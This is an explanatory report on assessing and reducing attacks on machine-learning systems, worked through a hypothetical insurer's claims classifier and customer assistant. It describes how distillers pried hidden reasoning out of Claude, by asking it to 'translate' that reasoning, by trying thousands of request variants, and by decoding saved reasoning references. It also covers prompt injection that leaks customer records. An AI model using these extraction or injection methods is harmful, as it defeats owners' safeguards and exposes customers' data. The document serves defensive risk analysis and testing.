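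Critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard. Fortune's business editor recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the company is defending its use of the lyrics as fair. These cases weaken any argument that learning from other people's text without permission is always theft. They don't excuse opening accounts with stolen cards or using another company's keys, which would be wrong whatever the attacker did with the replies.

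People also disagree about how much the copying achieved. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's September report says the company's own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a substantial effect plausible, but the experiments don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

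The US government has so far done more to publicise this kind of copying than to punish it. In an April memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. By mid-October, the government had not added the accused companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A month later, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). For now, model owners have to rely mainly on their own protections.

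### Giving away less in each answer

Reducing the detail in outputs limits what an attacker learns from each query. For a classifier, the owner can replace exact scores with labels or broad bands. In the 40-input example, removing scores meant that an attacker needed about twenty times as many queries to copy the model. That increase matters if each query requires an insurance claim, but hardly at all if queries are free. Rounding scores to whole percentages is a weaker measure, because an attacker can make larger changes to the inputs and average out the errors over more queries. A claims handler who sees only "investigate" can't tell a borderline case from an obvious fraud, so the insurer should keep System A's scores visible to its staff.

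Language model developers now hide the full reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because that text is especially useful for training. Attackers have responded by asking for it in other ways. One told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Another tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

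NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the replies to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. This can fail, since the agencies say the companies doing the copying check the quality of what they collect to detect such changes. It would also be a bad choice for System B, because the assistant would give deliberately worse information about their cover to any customer the insurer wrongly suspected.

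### Rate limits and identity checks

Rate limits help against a single impatient attacker and against large bills, but attackers can get around them by using more accounts, so how well a limit works depends on what another account costs. Anthropic can require people to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it has tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which attackers had often exploited.

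Identity checks fail when attackers use stolen identities or take over real customers' accounts. They also don't stop a company from buying saved conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the buyer never opens an account. The checks take some privacy from honest users, and the owner has to protect the copies of identity documents it collects.

In System B, the insurer already knows its policyholders, so it can require a login for detailed questions without collecting new data about them. An attacker would then have to buy policies or steal passwords to ask those questions.

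### Looking across accounts

Model extraction is easier to detect across a group of queries than in any single one, because each query may look plausible on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as a traffic-monitoring problem.

Suppose a competitor sent System B 50,000 questions over 90 days from 200 accounts. Each account would send fewer than three a day. Together they would add about 560 a day to the usual 10,000, which might look like a normal rise in demand. But if the questions all asked for a step-by-step explanation of a coverage decision, and customers normally sent about 100 such questions a day, the daily count would rise to about 660. That count would ordinarily vary by only about 10 in either direction, so the insurer would very likely notice. If the competitor instead spread the questions evenly over 50 types,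 each normally asked about 100 times a day, each type would rise by only about 11 a day, which is close to ordinary variation and much harder to detect. The insurer would then need other links between the accounts, such as payment cards, internet addresses or times of use.

Innocent customers can also look coordinated. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business workloads produce some of the same signals as an attack, so high query volume alone is weak evidence of one. For example, thousands of the insurer's customers would ask nearly the same question about roof damage after a storm.

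The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which reports that new measures cut the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The measures included restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts and conversations, classifiers that recognise attempts to extract it, and faster bans. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its safety system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At System B's volume, a rate of 0.1% per exchange would wrongly block about ten exchanges a day.

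The 90 to 99% reduction applies to reasoning text taken from Claude. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that this doesn't show that attackers gave up or stayed away from other suppliers. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu had already abandoned an attempt on Claude's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker.

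The measures were also expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic had given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic and didn't know how long the defences would last. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts more expensive. Honest customers may also have to pay when the filters block their requests by mistake, and presumably the victim of a stolen key would too.

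### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. For text, the owner's software can use a secret key to favour some words slightly wherever several would fit. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A student model trained on enough of this text may favour the same words, and the owner can test for this.

Watermarking produces evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. The owner can test a copy only after it exists, and must then persuade a court or a regulator to act. A copier can weaken the watermark by having another model rephrase the replies or by mixing them with other training text. Short factual answers, such as the date a policy ends, leave almost no room for a watermark. The insurer would gain little from a watermark unless it was prepared to sue.

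### Setting a query limit

A query limit should make an attack cost more than it is worth. If a copy takes *n* queries, each query costs the attacker *c*, each account costs *a*, and an account can send at most *Q* queries during the attack, then the total cost is about

*n* × *c* + (*n* / *Q*) × *a*

The attack stops being profitable when this exceeds the gain, *G*. If queries are free, as on System B, the insurer needs

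*Q* < *n* × *a* / *G*

An attacker gains at most what it would pay to get the same thing another way. A competitor can already download System B's original model, so copying the assistant would save the competitor only the work of preparing and checking its own training conversations. Suppose this saving is worth $60,000 and copying takes 50,000 exchanges over 90 days.

| How the attacker gets an account | Cost per account | Highest unprofitable limit per account over 90 days |
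|---|---|---|
| New email address | $1 | Less than 1 exchange |
| Stolen customer password | $6 | 5 |
| Cheapest insurance policy | $300 | 250 |
| Approval as an insurance broker | $2,000 | About 1,670 |

No workable query limit protects an assistant that gives full answers to anyone with an email address. The insurer could give anonymous visitors fixed answers to common questions and keep the full assistant for policyholders. The second row is a reason to require a code from the customer's phone at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

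To judge how a limit of 250 exchanges would affect policyholders, the insurer would compare it with honest customers' use. If its logs showed that 99% of them sent fewer than 120 exchanges in 90 days, the limit would affect very few. The insurer should apply the limit to the whole 90 days. A daily limit of 20 would allow 1,800 exchanges per account over that period, so the competitor would need only 28 policies, at a cost of $8,400. It could also obstruct a customer in the middle of a difficult claim, who might need 40 exchanges in one afternoon. The insurer could pass anyone who reached the limit to a member of staff.

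The result depends heavily on *n*, which is the least certain number. If 5,000 well-chosen exchanges were enough to make a useful copy, the limit for policyholders would fall to 25, and many honest customers would reach it. The insurer would then do better to keep the limit at 250, look for patterns across accounts, and accept that a determined competitor could copy the assistant's manner of answering.

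## Scoring and ranking the risks

The insurer can't put equal effort into preventing reworded claims, leaked records and a copied assistant, so it has to rank them. Most organisations rank risks with a table of likelihood and consequence. An analyst can also calculate scores from published attacks, trace the steps an attacker would have to take, or estimate losses in money. These methods can rank the same attacks differently, so the analyst needs to know what each one leaves out.

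### Likelihood-and-consequence tables

To use a table, the analyst puts each attack into one band for how often it is likely to succeed and another for how much damage one success would do. Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* warns that the bands need definitions, because a word such as "high" doesn't tell staff which rating to choose or show a later reader why they chose it. The insurer might define its bands like this:

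| Expected successes | Under $100,000 each | $100,000 to $1 million each | Over $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one a year | Medium | High | High |
| Between one a year and one in ten years | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than one in ten years | Low | Low | Medium |

According to *Cyber threat*, a paper on methods of assessing cyber risk, organisations use such tables largely because standards promote them and they seem easy. They are useful for setting aside attacks that are rare and do little damage, but much less reliable for ranking the rest.

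One problem is that each band covers a wide range. An attack that succeeds 0.11 times a year at $110,000 each time costs the insurer an average of $12,100 a year. One that succeeds 0.9 times a year at $900,000 each time costs it an average of $810,000. Both are rated "medium", although the second costs 67 times as much.

The table can also reverse the order of two risks. An attack that succeeds 0.09 times a year and costs $900,000 each time costs an average of $81,000 a year, but its rating is "low", below the attack that costs $12,100. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with hazards from leaking fuel. Inversions are especially likely when frequent events cost little and rare ones cost a lot, as is common in security, and a table can then rank risks worse than chance.

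Some organisations number the likelihood and impact bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. The numbers only show an order, so the result is less precise than it looks. A likelihood of 4 might mean ten times as often as a likelihood of 3, or only twice as often, so a product of 12 isn't necessarily worse than a product of 10. Ratings can't be added up either, since nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one.

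### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated way to rank attacks on machine-learning systems. It is meant for owners who know their system well but have no expertise in attacks. The owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how severe different harms would be, 18 cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder for that attacker, and four cover the model and its data. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. FRAME converts the answers about harms and conditions to numbers from 0 to 1, then scores nearly 80 attacks.

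It first calculates the feasibility of each attack *a* by multiplying the scores of all the conditions, or factors, that the attack depends on:

*F*(*a*) = Π Score(*f*)

Here *f* is a factor, such as how easily the attacker can change the training data, and Π means that the scores are multiplied together. Some attacks can be carried out digitally, for example through a web form, or physically, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. FRAME calculates a separate feasibility for each mode *m*:

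*Fₘ*(*a*) = *F*(*a*) × Score(*m*)

Score(*m*) is how easily the attacker can reach the model in that way. Multiplying many fractions produces numbers of very different sizes, so FRAME takes logarithms and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1:

*Nₘ*(*a*) = [log(*Fₘ*(*a*) + ε) − minₘ] / (maxₘ − minₘ)

*N* is the normalised feasibility. FRAME adds epsilon (ε), a small positive number, because zero has no logarithm. The terms minₘ and maxₘ are the lowest and highest values of log(*Fₘ* + ε) among the attacks on the list.

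FRAME then estimates how often the attack works, using a dataset of published experiments. If some experiments match both the attack and the system exactly, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the matching criteria step by step and takes a weighted average:

*Rₘ*(*a*) = Σ *wᵢBᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

*R* is the estimated success rate, *Bᵢ* is the average success rate of the experiments found at step *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that step, which is larger for closer matches. The likelihood of the attack in one mode, *Lₘ*, is *Nₘ* × *Rₘ*. FRAME combines the two modes into an overall likelihood:

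*L*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − *L*digital) × (1 − *L*physical)

The impact *I* depends on the severity of every harm *i* that the attack causes:

*I*(*a*) = 1 − Π (1 − Score(*i*))

The paper omits the first "1 −" from this equation, almost certainly by mistake. Shapira and colleagues write that impact increases with the number and severity of the harms, but in the printed version it would decrease, and an attack that caused the worst possible harm would have an impact of zero.

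The final score runs from 0 to 10:

*S*(*a*) = min(10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*), 10)

Some attacks get a risk score of zero regardless of the calculation. For example, FRAME rules out attacks that need confidence scores if the system reveals only decisions. It also rules out open-box attacks if the attacker has neither complete knowledge of the model nor full access to its workings.

Suppose the insurer uses FRAME to score a fraudster who rewords claims to get them past System A. The answers give 0.5 for how the system turns claims into values, 0.5 for its checks on incoming claims, 0.5 for the feedback that claimants receive and 0.8 for how easily the fraudster can submit a claim. Multiplying these gives a feasibility of 0.1. If the most feasible attack on the list has 0.8, at least one is impossible and ε is 0.001, then *N* is 0.69. With a success rate of 75% and a severity of 0.8, the score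 is 10 × 0.69 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 4.1.

### Why the scores are relative

That score of 4.1 depends on which other attacks are on the list. If the insurer removed the impossible attack and the fraudster's attack became the least feasible one left, *N* would fall from 0.69 to 0 and the score would also fall to 0, even though nothing about the fraudster or System A had changed.

Including the impossible attack could also change the ranking. Suppose the attack with a feasibility of 0.8 has a success rate of 40% and an impact of 0.6. It scores 2.4 either way, but it ranks below the fraudster's attack when the impossible attack is on the list and above the fraudster's attack when it is not.

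FRAME's own list is long enough that it will usually include an impossible attack. The lowest point on the scale then depends on ε, for which the paper gives no value. Changing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 would raise the fraudster's *N* from 0.69 to 0.85. When a whole mode is impossible, as physical attacks on a text classifier usually are, every attack has a physical feasibility of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The software presumably treats the result as zero.

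Normalisation also hides how difficult the attacks are overall. The most feasible attack always has an *N* of 1, even if it would be extremely hard to carry out. The published results fit this pattern. The same type of evasion attack scored 7.48 against an email filter and an image-ranking model, and 5.984 against two other models used by online shops. Since 5.984 is exactly 80% of 7.48, evasion probably had the maximum *N* and the same success rate in all four cases, and the owners differed only in how severe they thought the harm would be. Shapira and colleagues kept the owners' answers confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

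An owner can therefore use FRAME to compare attacks by one attacker on one system, but its scores are a poor way to compare systems or decide whether a risk is tolerable. The scores also depend on how many questions cover each obstacle. If one obstacle scores 0.5 and the designers split it into two questions that each score 0.5, feasibility falls to 0.25 although the attacker faces the same obstacle.

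### Where the success rates come from

Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of attacks from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. They checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They don't report how many of the mistakes involved success rates. Recording an 80% success rate as 40%, for example, would halve the likelihood used in a risk score.

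The dataset is also uneven. Computer vision accounts for 56% of its publications and cybersecurity for 21%. More than 80% of the recorded attacks target integrity, and only 4% target availability. FRAME would probably find few experiments on insurance claims, so System A's success rates might come largely from attacks on other kinds of data.

Even a correctly recorded success rate may come from a test that gave the attacker far more access than a real one would have. If the success rate fell from 75% to 15% because the fraudster could submit only 30 claims instead of hundreds of queries, the score would fall from 4.1 to 0.8. The experts who evaluated FRAME suggested adding a question about the number of queries, and this would help. Papers also tend to report attacks that worked, which probably raises the averages further.

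FRAME has a different problem when it recalculates a score after a defence. Shapira and colleagues demonstrate the recalculation with adversarial retraining, in which the owner trains the model on examples of an attack to make it more resistant. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining. In their example, a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8.

But the old score already includes the attack's success rate before the defence. If the defence cut that rate from 75% to 30%, the old score should be multiplied by 30/75, which gives 2.4. The paper's calculation counts the success rate twice, which makes the defence look more effective than it is.

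### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems: an email malware filter, three models for online shopping, and two that manage traffic on phone and satellite networks. People who worked on each system answered the questionnaire, saw the highest-ranked attacks and, in all six cases, agreed that these were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed the results as a group and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

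This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The owners and the experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their own opinions, and people often accept a plausible list that they wouldn't have written themselves. The experts also reached their ratings together, so the ratings don't show whether they would have agreed independently. A stronger test would have experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's results, then compare both rankings with one from an ordinary likelihood-and-consequence table.

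An attack can rank in the top five and still be unimportant. For the model that judges how relevant a product is to a search, the fifth-ranked attack was reconstructing training data. The experts gave it an average of 2 out of 10 for relevance. FRAME had also given it a low score, about 1.5, so an owner should look at the scores as well as the ranking.

### Expert ranking and attack graphs

An earlier method relies on expert judgement instead of published success rates. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues asked eight specialists to compare features of attacks in pairs. A typical question was which is harder for an attacker, getting data similar to the training set or manipulating a sensor, and by how much. People usually find such comparisons easier than scoring 20 features at once.

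The method also detects contradictions, such as an expert rating access to the model as harder to get than access to labels, labels as harder than sensors, and sensors as harder than the model. The researchers asked experts to revise their answers when the inconsistency passed a set limit. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers considered anything above 0.6 strong.

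The experts' judgements produced severity scores for different attacks, including these:

| Attack | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Closed-box membership inference | 7.7 |
| Stealing the model through a conventional intrusion | 7.0 |
| Open-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Open-box poisoning | 5.6 |

The experts gave more weight to the attacker's access and knowledge than to the damage, so these scores mainly reflect how little an attacker needs. This may explain why copying a model came first. FRAME gave it only 2.682 for a system that ranks product reviews. An organisation that copied the experts' scores into its own assessment would be using their view of a typical system.

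Bitton and colleagues therefore combined their scoring with attack graphs, which show the steps that lead to an attacker's goal in a particular system. If an attacker must complete several steps, the analyst multiplies the likelihoods of the steps. If either of two routes is enough, the combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂), assuming the routes are independent. A route's risk is its likelihood multiplied by its impact.

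In the paper's example, an attacker wants to evade a model that a company offers over the internet. The attacker could query the model until an input evades it, which has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is about 0.2. Alternatively, the attacker could break into a web server, use it to alter a database of training data, and poison the model. These three steps have likelihoods of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35, and the impact is 0.66. Multiplying all four numbers gives a risk of about 0.1, so the company should deal with the queries first even though poisoning would do more damage.

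The insurer would get a different result for System A, because claimants already write part of its training data and a fraudster wouldn't have to break into anything. Without the two break-ins, the risk of poisoning is 0.35 × 0.66, or 0.23, slightly above that of evasion. An attack graph makes this difference easy to see and shows which single step the owner could block to close a whole route.

The likelihood values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from an older version of CVSS, a standard for scoring software flaws, where they indicate how complicated a flaw is to exploit. Bitton and colleagues reuse them for attacks on models. The rule in their paper gives the lowest value to the best-performing attacks, but their example does the opposite, which makes more sense. These likelihoods aren't yearly probabilities, so the results can help an analyst compare attack routes but can't show whether a defence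 is worth its price.

### Estimating losses in money

To compare a risk with the price of a defence, the analyst can estimate the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = successful attacks per year × average cost of one

An attack that succeeds once in 20 years and costs $500,000 has an expected annual loss of 0.05 × $500,000, or $25,000. If a defence costs $10,000 a year and halves the number of successful attacks, it saves an average of $12,500 a year, so it is just worth buying. Unlike ratings, expected losses can be added together, as long as the same loss isn't counted twice.

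The main difficulty is that nobody knows the frequencies well. Incident databases can't supply them, so the insurer has to rely on its own records and the judgement of its staff. It could ask several people separately, before any discussion, to write down their lowest and highest plausible figures and their reasons.

A Monte Carlo simulation picks a value at random from each of those ranges, calculates the year's loss and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average loss and how often losses would exceed a given amount, but their accuracy depends on the ranges people put in. Mukherjee (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack*, used this method for a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system and estimated an annual loss of about $1.6 million. Criminals use ransomware against every kind of computer system, so that figure doesn't show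 what evasion or poisoning would typically cost another organisation.

### The insurer's assessment

The table below gives the insurer's central estimates, which assume that the insurer keeps the full text of System B's conversations for only 30 days and that the search software retrieves only the logged-in customer's records. Where many people's details leak, the insurer allows $40 per claim or conversation for notifying and helping those affected. The last column uses the bands from the likelihood-and-consequence table.

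| System and attack | Cost of one success | Successes per year | Expected annual loss | Table rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraudsters find a wording that passes | 30 claims × 10 weeks × $4,000 = $1.2 million | 0.5 | $600,000 | High |
| B: the log is left open to the internet | 60,000 conversations × $40 = $2.4 million | 0.04 | $96,000 | Medium |
| A: an intruder copies a year of claims and scores | 208,000 claims × $40 = $8.32 million | 0.01 | $83,200 | Medium |
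| A: an employee sells the weights to a fraud ring | Two wordings × $1.2 million = $2.4 million | 0.03 | $72,000 | Medium |
| A: an investigator marks false claims as honest | 4 claims × 50 weeks × $4,000 = $800,000 | 0.05 | $40,000 | Low |
| B: prompt injection exposes one customer's records | $5,000, mostly for staff time | 6 | $30,000 | Medium |
| B: someone edits a policy wording in the retrieval store | 100 customers × $5,000 = $500,000 | 0.05 | $25,000 | Low |
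| B: an attacker runs up the computing bill | $5,000 | 2 | $10,000 | Medium |
| B: a competitor copies the assistant | $60,000 | 0.1 | $6,000 | Low |

The estimate for the sale of the weights assumes that a ring able to practise in private would find two successful wordings instead of one. The $60,000 estimate for copying the assistant is what the competitor would save, which is probably more than the insurer would lose.

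The four attacks on System A add up to $795,200 a year and the five on System B to $167,000. System A's total is higher because it decides which claims get paid, so a fraudster can profit directly from its mistakes. System B's total is lower even though it is the public assistant, which strangers can talk to and whose mistakes can end up in the news.

The ratings would have misled the insurer in several places. Running up the computing bill is rated "medium" and costs $10,000 a year, while the dishonest investigator is rated "low" and costs $40,000. The risks rated "medium" also range widely, from $10,000 to $96,000 a year.

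FRAME could score only four of the nine attacks: the reworded claims, the false labels, the computing bill and the copied assistant. Its list omits prompt injection and the theft of data or weights by someone with a stolen password or a staff account. These omissions matter most for System B, where FRAME would miss the three most expensive attacks.

Expected loss also has a limitation, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. The theft of a year of claims costs an average of $83,200 a year, but that reflects no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a loss of over $8 million in the other. A large insurer could probably absorb that loss, but a small one might go bankrupt. The insurer should therefore keep a separate list of events that it couldn't afford even once.

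The amounts also leave out most of the harm to other people. A customer whose injuries become public may suffer far more than $40 of harm. The insurer may reasonably decide to deal with leaks of medical details before more expensive frauds, but it should record that as a decision. If it raised the $40 to move leaks up the ranking instead, later readers couldn't tell whether the figure was an estimate or reflected a preference.

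### Changing one estimate at a time

Since most of the estimates are uncertain, the analyst should check which ones the ranking depends on. The simplest way is to change one, leave the others alone and see whether the order changes:

| Estimate changed | New expected annual loss | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters find a wording once in ten years instead of once in two | $120,000 | 1 | 1 |
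| The yearly chance of an open log is 1% instead of 4% | $24,000 | 2 | 7 |
| The yearly chance of an employee selling the weights is 6% instead of 3% | $144,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Each year there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker gets past the search filter and copies all customer records | $230,000 | 6 | 2 |

Reworded claims remain the highest-ranked risk unless fraudsters succeed with them less than about once in 12 years. The insurer can therefore address this risk without a better estimate of how often fraudsters succeed.

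The other ranks are much less stable. The open log falls to seventh place if its estimated probability drops from 4% to 1%, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right. Daily external scans would reduce the uncertainty.

The last row tests the original estimate's assumption that the search filter always works and each prompt injection attack therefore exposes only one customer. Suppose the retrieval store covers a million customers. At $40 each, exposing all of them would cost $40 million, and a 0.5% chance of this adds $200,000 to the original $30,000. Even a one-in-600 chance per year would move prompt injection from sixth place to about second.

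Nobody at the insurer could tell a chance of one in 600 from one in 6,000 by judgement alone. The insurer would learn more by trying to retrieve one test customer's records from another test customer's account than by asking its staff for a more precise estimate.

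## Testing the assessment, choosing measures and deciding when to repeat it

The ranking shows which risks are likely to cost the insurer most, and a manager then has to decide what to do about each one. The insurer can avoid a risk by giving up the feature or data that creates it, reduce it with a safeguard, transfer some of the cost through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Safeguards rarely remove a risk completely, so somebody also has to accept what remains, called the residual risk.

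That person should be a manager who can pay for more protection or switch the system off. An engineer who can do neither has no real choice about accepting the risk. The insurer's first decisions might look like this:

| Risk | Decision | Main measure | Who accepts the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraudsters find a wording that passes | Reduce | Check 200 unflagged claims a week instead of 100 | Head of claims |
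| A: an intruder copies a year of claims | Reduce and transfer | Block connections from the internet, and insure losses above $1 million | Chief executive |
| A: an employee sells the weights | Reduce | Require two people to approve any copy | Head of claims |
| B: somebody leaves the log open to the internet | Reduce | Scan from outside every day | Head of customer service |
| B: prompt injection exposes records | Avoid and reduce | Send medical questions to staff, and fetch only the customer's own records | Head of customer service |
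| B: a competitor copies the assistant | Accept | Nothing beyond the existing query limit | Head of customer service |

Suppose checking a claim takes an hour of staff time, at $40 an hour. An extra 100 checks a week would cost $208,000 a year. The insurer would then notice a successful wording in about five weeks instead of ten, which would cut the expected annual loss from $600,000 to $300,000. The checks would also catch about one ordinary fraud every two weeks. The measure is worth buying, and the head of claims accepts the remaining expected loss of $300,000 a year.

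The record of that decision should include the amount, the assumptions behind it and an expiry date. Here the assumption is that fraudsters find a wording that works about once every two years, so two successes in one year should be a reason to reopen the decision.

Transferring a risk shifts only the financial loss. If the insurer bought a policy against data leaks, it might recover the cost of a leak, but it would still have to answer to its customers and regulators, and nobody could make the leaked injury details private again.

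Accepting a risk can also create a duty to tell people about it. Under ETSI's standard, a developer that can't resolve a threat must inform the system's operator, which must inform users. The insurer is both developer and operator, so it would have to warn System B's customers about prompt injection. It could advise them to check any promise of cover against their policy.

### Changing the system or strengthening the model

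*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most organisations should change the system around a model before trying to make the model robust, meaning hard for attackers to fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

The paper compares the costs with a simple formula. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary mistake costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

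*cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *cₐp* = (1 − *A* + *z*) × [*cₙ*(1 − *p*) + *cₐp*]

On the left, every attack succeeds, while on the right the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, an optimistic assumption. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the formula reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

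For System A, the two costs differ. About once every two years, a successful wording lets through 300 extra false claims at $4,000 each. The model handles 416,000 claims in that time, so *p* is about 0.07%. In a normal week the model also makes 200 false alarms at $40 each and misses 20 frauds at $4,000 each, an average of $400 per mistake. A robust version would break even if it were about 0.68 percentage points less accurate, which is 27 more mistakes a week.

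The result depends heavily on *p*. If fraudsters always had wording that worked, *p* would be 0.75%, and a robust model could be worthwhile even if it were 6.6 points less accurate. Checking random claims also gives the insurer a measured upper limit for *p*.

The paper also recommends requiring a login, adding fixed rules outside the model, and signing each training example together with its label so that later tampering can be detected. It suggests retraining every quarter so that attacks stop working, but for System A this could backfire if unnoticed false claims had entered the training data.

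### Eight reported attacks

The paper tests its argument on eight published cases from MITRE ATLAS and well-known research papers.

| What happened | Who did it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the trusted-program list of Cylance's antivirus product got malware past its model | Researchers, who reported it | A more robust model |
| A badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data | An outsider, who reported it | Better access control, marked data and a more robust model |
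| A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter helped emails get past the original | Researchers, who reported it | None, because other layers still worked |
| Stolen photos and deepfakes passed face checks at a Chinese government office, which lost $77 million | Criminals | Registration in person, or another identity check |
| Bing allegedly copied Google's search results | A competitor, which disputed Google's account | None |
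| Queries copied a translation model for one pair of languages | Academics | None, because copying every language would take too much work |
| A printed pattern on a hat defeated face recognition | Academics | Crop the image, or have a person look at it |
| A sound played during speech fooled a voice check | Academics | Accept only registered devices |

Six of the eight cases needed no change to the model, and only the fraud in China was clearly a crime. This supports the argument, but not strongly. The paper left out cases that had no detailed account elsewhere. Its risk ratings and remedies are the authors' judgements, and nobody tested whether the remedies would have stopped the attacks.

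Design changes help less when an attacker already has the model. Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could take it apart. The paper also makes exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models many others build on. It advises these organisations to assess their models' risks, make the riskiest models more robust and change the surrounding process. An insurer that pays claims has much in common with a bank, so it should at least test a robust version of System A.

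Later evidence has weakened some of the paper's other conclusions. In 2023 it rated poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic and expressed doubt that anybody would steal a model when they could build one. Researchers have since planted backdoors using 250 documents, and Anthropic has reported that companies collected tens of millions of exchanges to copy Claude. However, the case for design changes to address prompt injection has become stronger, because developers still have no training method that reliably prevents it.

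### Testing the assumptions

The insurer should start by testing the estimates that could change the ranking, such as the assumption that System B's search filter always works. Testers can try to reach one test customer's records from another's account. They can also read the filter's rules, because the filter is ordinary code.

In red teaming, people attack a system as a real adversary would, with the owner's permission. The NCSC expects the best results from teams that combine data science, software testing and knowledge of how people use the product. ETSI recommends independent testers. For System A, the team should include a fraud investigator and work within a real fraudster's limits, perhaps 30 claims and no view of the scores. If the team found a successful wording within those 30 claims, the insurer would have to raise its estimate of how often fraudsters succeed. Staff must stop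 payment on the test claims and keep them out of the training data.

Automated tools run known attacks quickly and in the same way each time, so they are useful for comparing one version of a model with the next. The NCSC lists several free ones. Counterfit combines several attack tools in one program, and CleverHans measures how easily small changes to an input fool a model. The insurer should check that a tool is still maintained before relying on it. A tool built around image attacks may also be of little use for testing a model that handles insurance claims.

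Canary records are invented entries that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The insurer could add a fictional customer to System B's retrieval store, with a working email address that appears nowhere else. If an email arrived at that address, or the customer's name appeared in somebody else's chat, the insurer would know that data had escaped. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* similarly suggests that owners of training data keep a clean copy offline and mark the working copy, so that a model trained on stolen data may be recognisable.

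Canaries can also test memorisation. Before fine-tuning, the insurer could put one invented policy number in the training conversations and keep 999 similar numbers out. Afterwards, it would calculate the probability the model assigns to each number in the same sentence. Without memorisation, the planted number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Running the test with numbers planted once, five times and 20 times would show how much repetition affects memorisation.

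A drill can test whether staff would notice a jump in errors. The security manager could add 30 invented false claims a week, worded so that System A passes them, and tell only the person who blocks the payments. The drill would show how long the claims team takes to notice, whom they call, and whether anyone on duty has authority to switch off the model. It should also test the fallback of checking claims by hand. At an hour each, checking all 4,000 weekly claims would take 100 full-time staff. If the insurer has 20, its plan has to specify which claims they check first.

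### Judging a test by what the system is for

A conventional penetration test succeeds when the tester gets into something, such as a server, an account or a database. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed that a test should also count as successful if an attacker with stated abilities can make a system violate one of its operational objectives, the outcomes that its owner needs it to preserve.

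For System B, one objective might be that no outsider ever receives a customer's records. The tester would proceed as follows:

1. List the assistant's behaviours that affect the objective, such as searching for records and including links in replies.
2. Identify what the attacker can influence. A dishonest plumber can write an invoice but can't log in.
3. Decide in advance what counts as failure, such as any part of a record reaching the plumber's server.
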